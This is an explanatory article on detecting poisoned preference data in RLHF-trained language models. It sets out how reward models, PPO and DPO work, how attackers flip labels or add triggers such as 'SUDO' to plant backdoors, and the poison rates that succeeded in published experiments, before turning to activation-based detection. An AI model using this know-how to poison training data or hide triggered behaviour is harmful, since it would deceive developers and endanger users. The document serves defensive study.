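# Detecting poisoned preference data in RLHF-trained models by inspecting their internals

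## How does preference training work, and where can its signal be tampered with?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard stage in building a chat model, trains a language model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. These judgements come from many people, often outside the company that trains the model, and any of them could tamper with what they supply. Such tampering is a form of data poisoning, in which an attacker changes training data to change what a model learns. The best-studied outcome is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd word or a fixed phrase.

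A model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests because the testers do not know the trigger. This is why researchers are interested in inspecting a model's internals, meaning its stored weights or the numbers it computes while processing text, instead of judging it by its answers alone. They built most inspection methods for image and text classifiers, but preference training differs from classification in two ways that matter for detection. Each label compares two texts instead of naming a class, and the signal often passes through a second model before it reaches the one that users talk to.

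### From demonstrations to preference pairs

Training starts from a base model, which has learned to continue text from the web and other sources. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on example conversations so that it answers a question instead of extending it. The preference stages then adjust which answers it tends to give. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment that set the pattern. It used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, 33,000 with human rankings of answers, and 31,000 with no human labels for the final reinforcement learning. Labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, so one dishonest ranking can add 36 wrong comparisons to the data.

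*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook revised in September 2026, describes how the process has since expanded to include many rounds of training, preference labels from other language models, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this last method, a program checks the answers to mathematics or coding problems. Developers of the latest models have not made public how they balance human and machine labels.

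A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label marking the preferred answer. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a real pair from a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. The prompt is a question about why many people refuse the COVID-19 vaccine. In answer A, the assistant says that some people fear side effects and admits that it has no good perspective on the matter. In answer B, it declines to speculate, giving as its reason that the vaccines have proved safe. The annotator preferred A, but a reasonable person could have chosen B, so a detector that flags labels that seem wrong could also flag honest ones.

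### The reward model

The classic pipeline next trains a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. The link between scores and human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $r$ the score. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so the left-hand side is a probability. Only the difference between the scores counts, and adding a constant to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising, on average over all pairs,

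$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose a half-trained reward model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.4. The difference of 0.8 corresponds to a 69% probability that a person prefers A, and if the label also favors A, the loss is 0.37. If an attacker swaps the label, the text and scores stay the same, but the difference in the formula becomes −0.8 and the loss rises to 1.17. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference grows in size from 0.31 to 0.69 and changes direction. Because the false label contradicts what the model has already learned, it pushes the score difference more than twice as hard as the true label did, at least until the model has learned the false label.

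### Optimising the policy: PPO and DPO

The language model in training is called the policy. In the classic pipeline it writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning method named proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

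The first term is the average score over prompts $x$ and answers $y$ sampled from the policy $\pi$. In the second term, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from that copy. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy has become 20 times as likely as the frozen copy to write a certain answer, the penalty subtracts about 0.3 points from that answer's reward (0.1 times the natural logarithm of 20). The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. It also makes an attack harder, because a harmful answer that the frozen copy would almost never write must first be sampled and then earn enough reward to outweigh the penalty.

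Answers A and B are no longer used at this stage. The policy writes its own answer to the vaccine question, if it comes up at all, and the annotator's label affects training only through the reward model's weights. The attack in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) assumes that developers reuse the reward model's prompts for PPO. The attacker's triggers therefore reappear during PPO, even though the attacker can no longer label anything.

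Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the detour. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the PPO objective has an exact solution. For a given reward $r$, the best policy $\pi^*$ is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is a factor that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when Bradley–Terry subtracts one answer's reward from the other's. What remains is a loss that contains no reward model:

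$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \hat r(x,y)=\beta\big(\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The quantity $\hat r$ acts as an implicit reward, which is high for answers that training has made more likely than they were in the frozen copy. A training step on the vaccine pair raises the probability of A and lowers that of B, with a larger update when the implicit rewards rank B above A. The attacker's label therefore acts on the policy directly, without a separate reward model that could dilute its effect.

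In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) write the label as a factor of +1 or −1 inside $\sigma$, so tampering with a label changes its sign. For a simplified class of policies, they prove that each sign change shifts the training gradient by $\beta$ times the difference between the two answers' features, regardless of the policy's current state.

### Where an attacker can reach in

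| Point of tampering | What the attacker changes | Who could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Adds a trigger, or steers the choice of topics | Annotators who write prompts, users whose conversations the developer collects, data suppliers, insiders |
| Labels | Swaps the preferred and rejected answers | Annotators, users who rate answers, data suppliers, insiders |
| Reward model | Alters its weights, or substitutes another model | Publishers of downloadable models, insiders |
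| Grader in reinforcement learning | Alters the checking program, or the instructions of a model that acts as judge | Authors of shared training software, insiders |

Annotators have the most natural opportunity to tamper with preference data. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They screened them for skill at recognising harmful text, but this doesn't test whether they act in good faith. Rando and Tramèr model a malicious annotator who writes prompts, sees two answers from the model and marks the more harmful one as better. Honest annotators also disagree often, which would help hide such an attacker. The labelers whom Ouyang and colleagues trained agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

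A data supplier can tamper with more of the data than any single annotator can. Lambert describes contracts under which a vendor delivers preference data in weekly batches over about six weeks, with a smaller contract costing about $500,000. A supplier of finished pairs could alter the answers as well as the prompts and labels. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) raises the possibility that adversaries could infiltrate the contractors who gather fine-tuning data. Ordinary users can also influence the signal when developers train on ratings from a chat interface. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that someone who only publishes web pages might reach the pretraining corpus but has no access to the later stages of training.

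An attacker usually corrupts the reward model through its training pairs, but may also tamper with it directly. Lambert notes that many teams avoid the cost of collecting preferences by using an off-the-shelf reward model. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) lists model repositories and open-source components among the points where a backdoor can enter a reinforcement-learning system. The paper covers deep reinforcement learning in general, so applying it to reward models for language models is a small inference.

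Sanderson and colleagues observe that when a program does the grading, there are no preference labels to falsify. But this stage can still be attacked. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor using only poisoned prompts, without changing the grader.

The attacker's goal matters as much as the point of entry. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes backdoor attacks, which append a trigger to the prompt and swap the label, from attacks that only swap labels. Sanderson and colleagues built a backdoor version of the vaccine pair by adding the sentence "I need an honest answer, no games" to the prompt and making B the winner. From many such pairs, the reward model learns to reverse its ranking only when the sentence is present. Poisoning without a trigger shifts behaviour everywhere or across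 a whole topic, so ordinary testing is more likely to catch it, but there is no odd phrase for a detector to find.

The literature uses "label flipping" loosely, and Sanderson and colleagues apply it to their triggered pairs too. Strictly, a label flip leaves the text of the pair unchanged. An attacker who can only flip labels has fewer options than one who can add data, as *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) notes, but needs less access. Pathmanathan and colleagues consider universal backdoors the less practical threat because the annotator must be able to write into the prompt. But an attacker could in principle create a backdoor without editing any text, by flipping labels only on prompts that mention a particular company so that the company's name becomes the trigger.

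### What a defender can inspect

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token from that token's vector and those of the tokens before it, then adds the update to the token's vector. This running total is called the residual stream, and most detectors read from it. Activations are all the numbers the network computes for a given input, while weights are the fixed numbers, set in training, that determine the computation. Llama-2 7B, one of the models that Rando and Tramèr attacked, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token in its residual stream. A 100-token answer therefore produces about 13 million readings, so detectors usually use only a few layers and often a single token.

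In a reward model, the obvious token to inspect is the last one in the answer, because in the standard design that Lambert describes, the score is a weighted sum of the final layer's activations at that token. The policy has the same kind of network except for the last step, which converts the activations into probabilities for the next token.

Defenders can inspect the training pairs, the reward model, or the policy. They can screen the pairs before training by running each one through a model and looking for unusual activations. Strict label flips are hard to detect this way, because a model that has not trained on the labels computes the same activations for answers A and B whichever of them won. Defenders can detect the flip only from a mismatch between the activations and the label. A reward model exists only in pipelines that train one; after DPO, a defender can at most compute the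 implicit reward from the policy and its frozen copy. The policy is often the only one of the three available to someone who downloads a finished model. A backdoor remains in the policy's weights, but it may affect activations only when the input contains the trigger, which the defender usually does not know.

### Measuring detection

Most detectors give each item a suspicion score and flag everything above a threshold. Recall is the share of poisoned items that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags. For example, a dataset might contain ten preference pairs, two of them poisoned. The poisoned pairs score 0.9 and 0.4, one clean pair scores 0.6, and the other seven clean pairs score 0.3 or less. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags one of the two poisoned pairs and one of the eight clean pairs, so recall is 50% and the false positive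 rate is 12.5%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 raises recall to 100% without changing the false positive rate.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. In the example, the poisoned pair scores higher in 15 of the 16 possible comparisons between a poisoned pair and a clean one, so the AUROC is 0.94.

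Poisoned pairs are rare in practice, so even a detector with 100% recall and a 12.5% false positive rate would raise mostly false alarms. The part of the Anthropic dataset that Pathmanathan and colleagues used holds 42,537 pairs. At a poison rate (the share of pairs that an attacker has tampered with) of 0.5%, about 212 of them are poisoned. The detector would flag all 212 along with roughly 5,290 clean pairs, so about 96% of its alarms would be false. Discarding everything it flags would lose an eighth of the clean data, which a developer might accept. Checking each alarm by hand would mean rereading about 5,500 pairs on which honest annotators often disagree.

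## What have attacks on preference data and reward models achieved?

The 0.5% poison rate in that example is the lowest that Rando and Tramèr tested in their 2023 experiment, which most later studies compare their results to. Poisoning that share of the preference pairs was enough to backdoor the reward model, but backdooring the policy required about ten times as many poisoned pairs. Later attacks have narrowed this gap, though mostly for attackers with more knowledge or access than a single dishonest annotator has.

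### A trigger word in human feedback

Rando and Tramèr used the part of the Anthropic dataset in which annotators marked the less harmful of two answers. They added the word "SUDO" to the prompt and swapped the labels in a random share of the pairs. They then trained Llama-2 reward models with 7 billion (7B) and 13 billion (13B) parameters on this data and tested them on about 2,200 new pairs, with and without the trigger. Accuracy here means the percentage of test pairs in which the reward model gave the safer answer the higher score.

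| Poison rate | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 1% | 74.6 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 42.0 |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
| 4% | 74.0 | 30.4 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

With 0.5% of the pairs poisoned, accuracy on triggered prompts fell from about 75% to 44%, averaged over the two model sizes. At 50%, the reward model would have no preference between safe and harmful answers, so 44% is a slight preference for harmful ones. If the 7B model had reversed all its rankings, its accuracy would have been about 27%, which is roughly what it was at poison rates of 5% and 10%. Six other trigger strings, including a single dollar sign, worked about as well.

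The results in the columns without the trigger barely change, because the poisoned pairs contradict the honest ones only where the trigger appears. A reward model can therefore learn from both, and a test set without triggers measures only what it learned from the honest ones. Most of the differences between clean and poisoned reward models are about one percentage point, roughly the error expected from chance with 2,200 test pairs. Searching the data for harmful prompts doesn't reveal the poisoning either, because harmlessness data is supposed to contain them.

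### Why the backdoor often failed to reach the policy

Rando and Tramèr then used the poisoned 7B reward models to train 7B and 13B policies with PPO. They gave each policy 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, and a clean reward model rated the answers. The backdoor emerged in both sizes at a poison rate of 5% and grew stronger at 10%. One prompt asked whether it would be best to run over a person blocking the user's car. With the trigger, the policies trained at a 4% poison rate still objected or dodged the question. At 5% the 13B policy said yes and the 7B policy rambled, and at 10% both said yes. The average harmlessness score for answers to prompts without the trigger stayed the same throughout.

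During PPO, the policy generates its own answers, so a harmful answer can be rewarded only if the policy produces it. At a poison rate of 0.5%, one training prompt in 200 contains the trigger, and even on those prompts the reward model scores the harmful answer higher only slightly more than half the time. A higher poison rate puts the trigger in more prompts and makes the reward model favour harmful answers by a wider margin.

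These two effects are hard to separate. The 7B reward model was almost as thoroughly reversed at a 4% poison rate as at 5%, but only the 5% rate produced a backdoor in the policy. Running PPO for two passes through the data made the attack succeed at 3%, but the backdoor was weaker than after one pass at 5%, even though the policy was trained on more triggered prompts in total. Rando and Tramèr conclude that the poison rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the policy sees. They also suggest that RLHF is robust to poison because it has to be robust to disagreement among honest annotators, but they did not test this.

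An attack with a narrower goal required a lower poisoning rate. Poisoning only prompts about murder worked at a rate of 3%, but the resulting backdoor spread poorly to other harmful topics.

PPO makes the backdoor harder to plant, but it also helps the attacker by making the backdoor more general. Supervised fine-tuning on the same poisoned data, at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, did not produce a backdoor that worked on unfamiliar prompts, whereas PPO did.

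Rando and Tramèr call a 5% poison rate likely impractical, but that depends on who the attacker is. If the roughly 40 contractors of Ouyang and colleagues had shared the work equally, two of them would have supplied 5% of the labels. The experiment's conditions favored the attacker through the reuse of prompts and the assumption that nobody checks the labels.

### One training stage fewer

DPO trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. Pathmanathan and colleagues repeated the attack with DPO on the same dataset and reported that poisoning 0.5% of the pairs could be enough, but only when the attacker selected them with the help of a model trained on the clean data. With randomly chosen pairs, the attack needed about 4% to 5%, much the same as with PPO.

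Choosing which pairs to poison made the attack on Llama 2 7B more effective. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of answers to triggered prompts from 1 to 5. After five passes through data with 0.5% poison, the average was 2.26 for random pairs and 3.42 for selected ones. Random poisoning reached 3.43 only at a rate of 4%. The number of passes also mattered. After two passes at 0.5%, selected pairs scored 2.09 and random ones 1.99. Mistral 7B was harder to poison at this rate. Its results use a different measure, the gap in a clean reward model's scores between answers with and without the trigger. The gap was 1.62 after five passes at 0.5% and 4.57 at 1%. The often-quoted 0.5% poisoning rate is therefore closer to a lower limit than to a typical requirement.

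Selecting which pairs to poison had not consistently helped against the classic pipeline. Rando and Tramèr tried poisoning only the pairs with the clearest difference in harmfulness. On their 7B reward model, this worked worse than random poisoning at a 0.5% poisoning rate, better at 3%, and no better at higher rates. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that the two-level structure of PPO training protects it from selected poison. This is plausible because an influential pair changes only the reward model, and the policy then learns from other answers, which the attacker did not select. However, the experiments do not isolate this cause. Random poisoning has the same threshold with or without a separate reward model, which suggests that removing this stage is of little use to an attacker who cannot select pairs.

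An attacker also needs to know the target model to select pairs well. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22% of their top 0.5% most influential pairs, but the most influential pairs for Llama 2 7B had almost no overlap with those for either model. An attacker who has only a substitute for the target model would therefore lose some or nearly all of the advantage of selecting pairs.

A lower $\beta$, which weakens the penalty for drifting from the frozen copy, also made the backdoor stronger. When Pathmanathan and colleagues removed the trigger and only flipped labels, the attack needed far more poisoned data. On Mistral 7B, flipping a selected 25% of the pairs had about the same effect as flipping a random 50%. At such rates the attacker overrides the honest annotators on a large part of the data, which would be noticeable without looking inside the model.

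### Changing what the model mentions, and how long it talks

Attackers with more modest aims than making a model harmful on every topic have succeeded without a trigger. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a company, organisation or group favourably or unfavourably. They ran 24 attacks, covering six targets (including Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees), two sentiments and two datasets. They added new preference pairs with fluent answers that mention the target, rather than altering existing pairs. The additions amounted to 1% of a large dataset based on Reddit votes and 4.6% of the helpfulness part of the Anthropic data.

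The poisoned 3-billion-parameter reward models preferred the planted answers to the ones people had originally chosen in 80% to 95% of comparisons, averaged over the six targets. Poisoning explains only part of this on the Reddit data, where clean reward models already preferred the planted answers 62% to 67% of the time, perhaps because a language model had written them. It explains most of the effect on the Anthropic data, where the clean figures were only 14% to 31%. Poisoning did not change accuracy on ordinary pairs, which was about 72% on both datasets.

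The policy, an 11-billion-parameter model, was trained with best-of-N, a simpler method than PPO. In each of three rounds, the policy wrote 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best one, and the policy trained on the picked answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the desired mentions kept increasing and reached at least 10% of answers, and 18 of the 24 attacks did so. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In 10 of the 12 positive attacks, the final policy praised the target in at least 95% of its answers, often when the target had nothing to do with the question. Five of the negative attacks produced the desired mention in 3% of answers or fewer.

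Here too, success depended on what the policy was already likely to write. The attacker had also poisoned the supervised fine-tuning data, and the attack succeeded whenever the fine-tuned model produced the desired mention in more than 5.3% of its samples. With one exception, attacks failed when the reward model preferred the planted answers in less than 82.8% of comparisons. These results fit the explanation for PPO's resistance, which is that an attack works only if the policy produces the behaviour and the reward model strongly favours it.

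*On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), also known as *RLHFPoison*, studies an attacker with still less power, who can only swap labels and wants the policy to write longer answers. Flipping selected labels lengthened the answers without harming safety, and a clean reward model even rated them slightly higher than before. Random flips had little effect on length and made the policy more harmful. A developer who watches for a loss of safety would therefore notice the random flips but miss the selected ones. Longer answers take more compute to generate, and the experiment shows that flipping labels alone can change one property of a policy without worsening results on the usual safety measures.

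### How the effect varies with the poison rate and the model

Most of these experiments covered one to three models. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) applied the same two attacks to each of 21 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, all trained with DPO. The first attack poisoned 3% of the Anthropic data to make the model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. The second poisoned 5% of another dataset to make answers worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or honesty. The trigger was an ordinary sentence, "What do you think?", at the end of the prompt.

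The first attack's effect varied widely between models. Averaged over the four subjects, the trigger raised the frequency of the planted mention by 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5 9B and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5 14B. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. The average effect rose from 8 points in the smallest Qwen-2.5 model to 78 in the largest, but fell from 67 points in Llama-2 7B to 12 in Llama-2 13B. The second attack's effect was more consistent across models. It cut helpfulness by 21% to 58%, but honesty by less than 12% in every model. Without the trigger, behaviour mostly stayed within 2% of that of a clean model.

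Fu and colleagues also varied the poison rate between 0.01% and 5% in three of the models, and found that the logarithm of the frequency rises in a roughly straight line with the poison rate. For a small model named Phi-2 and the word "Tesla", their fitted formula is

$$\log f = 93.94\,r - 7.22$$

where $f$ is the share of answers that mention Tesla and $r$ is the poison rate, both written as fractions. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 2.6. The formula gives 0.07% without poison and 1.2% at a rate of 3%, close to the increase of 1.3 points that Fu and colleagues measured.

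They take this relationship as evidence that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model. The formula supports a weaker conclusion. The steepest of their six fitted lines, for Llama-3 8B and "Trump", implies that the first 0.1% of poison raises the frequency by a fifth, from 0.8% to 0.9% of answers. The large changes come later, because each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the effect. The line must also stop fitting at some point, since at 3% poison it predicts a frequency of 189%, while the measured increase was 86 percentage points. It describes the early growth of the effect but gives little information about where the effect levels off.

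The choice of training method made only a moderate difference. In a test on Llama-2 7B, helpfulness and harmlessness fell by an average of 30% with DPO, 29% with a DPO variant designed to cope with noisy labels, and 23% with IPO, the most resistant alternative.

A backdoor can respond to a range of inputs, so a defender may find it through a trigger that the attacker never used. Fu and colleagues put the years 2024 and 2025 in the poisoned prompts and 2022 and 2023 in the clean ones. The trained models also misbehaved when the prompt named 2026 or 2027, which had never appeared in training. Rewordings of the trigger "What do you think?" worked too, though much less well.

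### Attacks published in 2026

#### Label flips in fixed datasets

Work on offline RLHF, in which the preference dataset is fixed before training starts, has begun to establish how many changes an attacker needs. For the simplified policies described earlier, Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the clean training loss at the policy that the attacker wants. Its length measures how strongly the honest data pulls the model away from that policy. Each flip can cancel at most $2\beta$ of this pull, so the number of flips is at least

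$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}{2\beta}$$

If the length is 10 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 50 flips. The attacker may need many more, because the flips must also push in the right direction. Yang and colleagues give conditions under which flipping a given number of pairs would fail, whichever pairs the attacker chose. One example is when each pair has a weak effect and the effects point in many different directions.

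A smaller $\beta$ makes each flip weaker here, whereas Pathmanathan and colleagues found that it made their backdoor stronger. The set-ups differ, because the simplified training loss has a separate term that keeps the policy near its starting point, while in ordinary DPO $\beta$ does this.

In small experiments, Yang and colleagues constructed an attack they knew to be possible on pairs from the Reddit-based dataset, then checked whether their algorithms could recover it. In the case that both algorithms handled, they found all seven flipped labels among 50 pairs. Retraining on the altered labels left the policy about 19 times further from the clean policy than from its target in a related test. These results demonstrate the principle for a simple policy on top of fixed features, but a full language model may respond differently.

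How much data an attacker must add depends on the goal. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* analyses how many invented preference pairs it takes to make a learner adopt a complete target policy. According to Yang and colleagues, the number grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. Planting a single triggered behaviour is a much smaller task, so this result doesn't rule out backdoors that need few invented pairs.

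#### Images with correct labels

Developers now also use DPO to train vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, October 2026) poisoned this training by changing only the images, leaving the prompts, answers and labels intact. The changes were no more than about 3% of the brightness range at any point, which people would hardly notice. In each poisoned pair, the preferred answer really was the better one.

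Qwen3-VL-2B then gave wrong answers about unaltered images. With 2% of the pairs poisoned, it identified Donald Trump as Joe Biden in 80% of test images and called red traffic lights green in 98%. With 5% poisoned, it called red cars blue in 67%. It still identified Biden correctly in 86% of images, compared with 88.5% after clean training, and did better than the cleanly trained model on green lights and blue cars. Random changes to the images had almost no effect, so the attack depends on carefully constructed changes. To construct them, the attacker needs the initial model's weights, which are public for many models.

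For comparison, Jian and Yang also ran an attack that only swapped labels, at the same poison rates. It succeeded in 84% of cases on people, 99% on traffic lights and 64% on cars, so keeping every label correct made the attack only slightly less effective. A check for wrong labels has nothing to find, and there is no trigger to look for either. The attack does leave altered images in the training data, which may or may not be easier to find. It has no direct equivalent for text, where any change to a prompt is visible.

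#### Rewards from automatic checkers

Guo and colleagues planted their backdoor in training with verifiable rewards by adding 200 poisoned prompts to 8,000 to 13,000 ordinary tasks in mathematics, science or programming, a share of about 2%. The poisoned prompts caused the unaltered checker to reward answers that complied with a harmful request. Across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, between 60% and 76% of triggered harmful requests succeeded after training, compared with 9% to 25% in the original models. Performance on the ordinary tasks stayed within about a percentage point of that of cleanly trained models.

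The trigger is a long instruction rather than a single word, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge would make it easier to detect. It also has some effect without poisoning. On one set of harmful requests, adding it to the unpoisoned Qwen2.5 7B raised the success rate from 2% to 18%. Poisoned training raised the rate further to 59%, so most of the increase comes from the backdoor. Longer reasoning did not protect a small reasoning model, in which the attack succeeded 83% of the time when the chain of reasoning was short and 87% when it was longest.

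Their comparison of training methods supports the earlier finding about PPO. Supervised fine-tuning needed only about 50 poisoned examples to have the same effect as 200 in training with checkers. RLHF was the hardest to attack, even when they poisoned both the reward model and the training prompts. Reinforcement learning again produced the more general backdoor. On kinds of harmful behaviour absent from the poisoned data, a model attacked through the checker complied 82% of the time, compared with 39% for one attacked through fine-tuning.

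Guo and colleagues also found that 200 prompts worked about equally well whatever the size of the training set, while Rando and Tramèr had found that success depended on the poison rate. A likely reason for the difference is that clean preference pairs teach a reward model to penalise harmful answers, which dilutes the poison, whereas clean mathematics problems do not change how a checker scores. If 200 prompts were still enough for much larger datasets, the poison rate would be tiny, and a detector would have to find the poisoned items among many more clean ones. The experiments used datasets well below that size.

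### Attacks outside research

None of these papers reports a real attack on the preference data or reward model of a system in public use. In its overview, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) also bases its account of the danger on experiments and theoretical analysis. A successful backdoor would be hard to notice, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

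Baumgärtner and colleagues note that developers rely on public preference datasets, which gives attackers an opportunity to influence models. They name marketing teams among those who might want to change what a model recommends. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, present an attack through publicly available RLHF tools, which people can use without machine learning expertise.

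Among the experiments that state model size, the largest model has 14 billion parameters. The experiments give a fair idea of what an attacker can do to small open models, but the thresholds for the far larger models that most people use are unknown.

| Attack | Target | Poison rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger word and swapped labels (Rando and Tramèr) | Llama-2 7B and 13B reward models | 0.5% | Accuracy on triggered prompts falls from about 75% to 44% |
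| The same attack, followed by PPO | Llama-2 7B and 13B policies | 5%; 3% with two passes or a single topic | Harmful answers when the trigger is present |
| Trigger and swapped labels, followed by DPO (Pathmanathan and colleagues) | Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B | From 0.5% for selected pairs; 4–5% for random ones | Harmful answers when the trigger is present |
| Swapped labels without a trigger (Pathmanathan and colleagues) | Mistral 7B trained with DPO | 25% selected or 50% random | More harmful answers in general |
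| Added pairs that praise or criticise a target (Baumgärtner and colleagues) | 3B reward model and 11B policy | 1% or 4.6% | 18 of 24 attacks succeed |
| Swapped labels (Wang and colleagues) | Policy trained with RLHF | A selected subset of labels | Longer answers, with safety preserved |
| Trigger sentence and planted mentions (Fu and colleagues) | 21 models trained with DPO | 3% | Mentions rise by 0.7 to 82 percentage points |
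| Trigger sentence and swapped labels (Fu and colleagues) | The same 21 models | 5% | Helpfulness falls by 21% to 58% |
| Swapped labels (Yang and colleagues) | Simplified DPO policy | 7 of 50 pairs | Policy moves close to the attacker's target |
| Altered images with correct labels (Jian and Yang) | Qwen3-VL-2B trained with DPO | 2–5% | Wrong answers on 67% to 98% of target images |
| Poisoned prompts with an unaltered checker (Guo and colleagues) | Five models, 3B to 14B | About 2% (200 prompts) | 60% to 76% of triggered harmful requests succeed |

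## How do activation statistics expose poisoned training data?

Every attack in the table above depends on altered training items. A developer who suspects an attack can still train a model on the data, then run each item through the trained model and look for a group whose activations differ from the rest. Later searches of this kind follow two methods published in 2018, activation clustering and spectral signatures, which researchers still use as reference points. The results below come from models that classify images or film reviews, or that summarise code, so any conclusions about preference data are inferences.

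### Why a backdoor can leave a trace

Suppose an attacker adds pictures of stop signs with sticky notes on them to a training set, labeled "speed limit". A classifier trained on this data gives the same answer for a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a note, but it relies on the features of speed-limit signs for the first and on the features of a stop sign combined with the note for the second. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) argued in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that this difference should be evident in the activations. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) gives the same reasoning for computer programs, saying that the model responds to the meaning of a clean program but to the trigger in a poisoned one.

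Training may also enlarge the difference between poisoned and clean examples. A trigger can be as small as one pixel, which barely changes an image's pixel values. But it predicts the attacker's label very reliably, so a network that amplifies it in later layers makes fewer errors on the training data. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) give this explanation in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, where their detector failed on raw pixels but worked on the activations of later layers. Chen and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they poisoned 10% of each class in a set of handwritten digits. Clustering the pixels correctly sorted 59% of the images into clean and poisoned, while clustering the activations correctly sorted nearly all of them.

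Latent separability is the assumption that poisoned and clean items produce visibly different activations. The assumption is plausible but not guaranteed, because a backdoor only has to change the output, and a small change in the activations may be enough to do that. The difference also appears only after a model has learned the trigger, so the developer has to train one model on the untrusted data to find the poison and another after removing it.

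### Activation clustering

The algorithm of Chen and colleagues has six steps:

1. Train a classifier on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training item through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output.
3. Group the items by class and treat each class separately.
4. Reduce each item's activations to about ten numbers, because distances become less informative in thousands of dimensions. Chen and colleagues used independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions in the data.
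5. Split each class in two with k-means, a method that assigns every item to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the groups stop changing.
6. Examine the two clusters, usually the smaller one, for signs of poisoning.

The last step is necessary because k-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out. Chen and colleagues propose three tests, the simplest of which uses cluster size. Their clean classes split roughly evenly, or 70 to 30 at worst, so a cluster with 10% of the class is suspicious if the developer expects no more than 10% to be poisoned.

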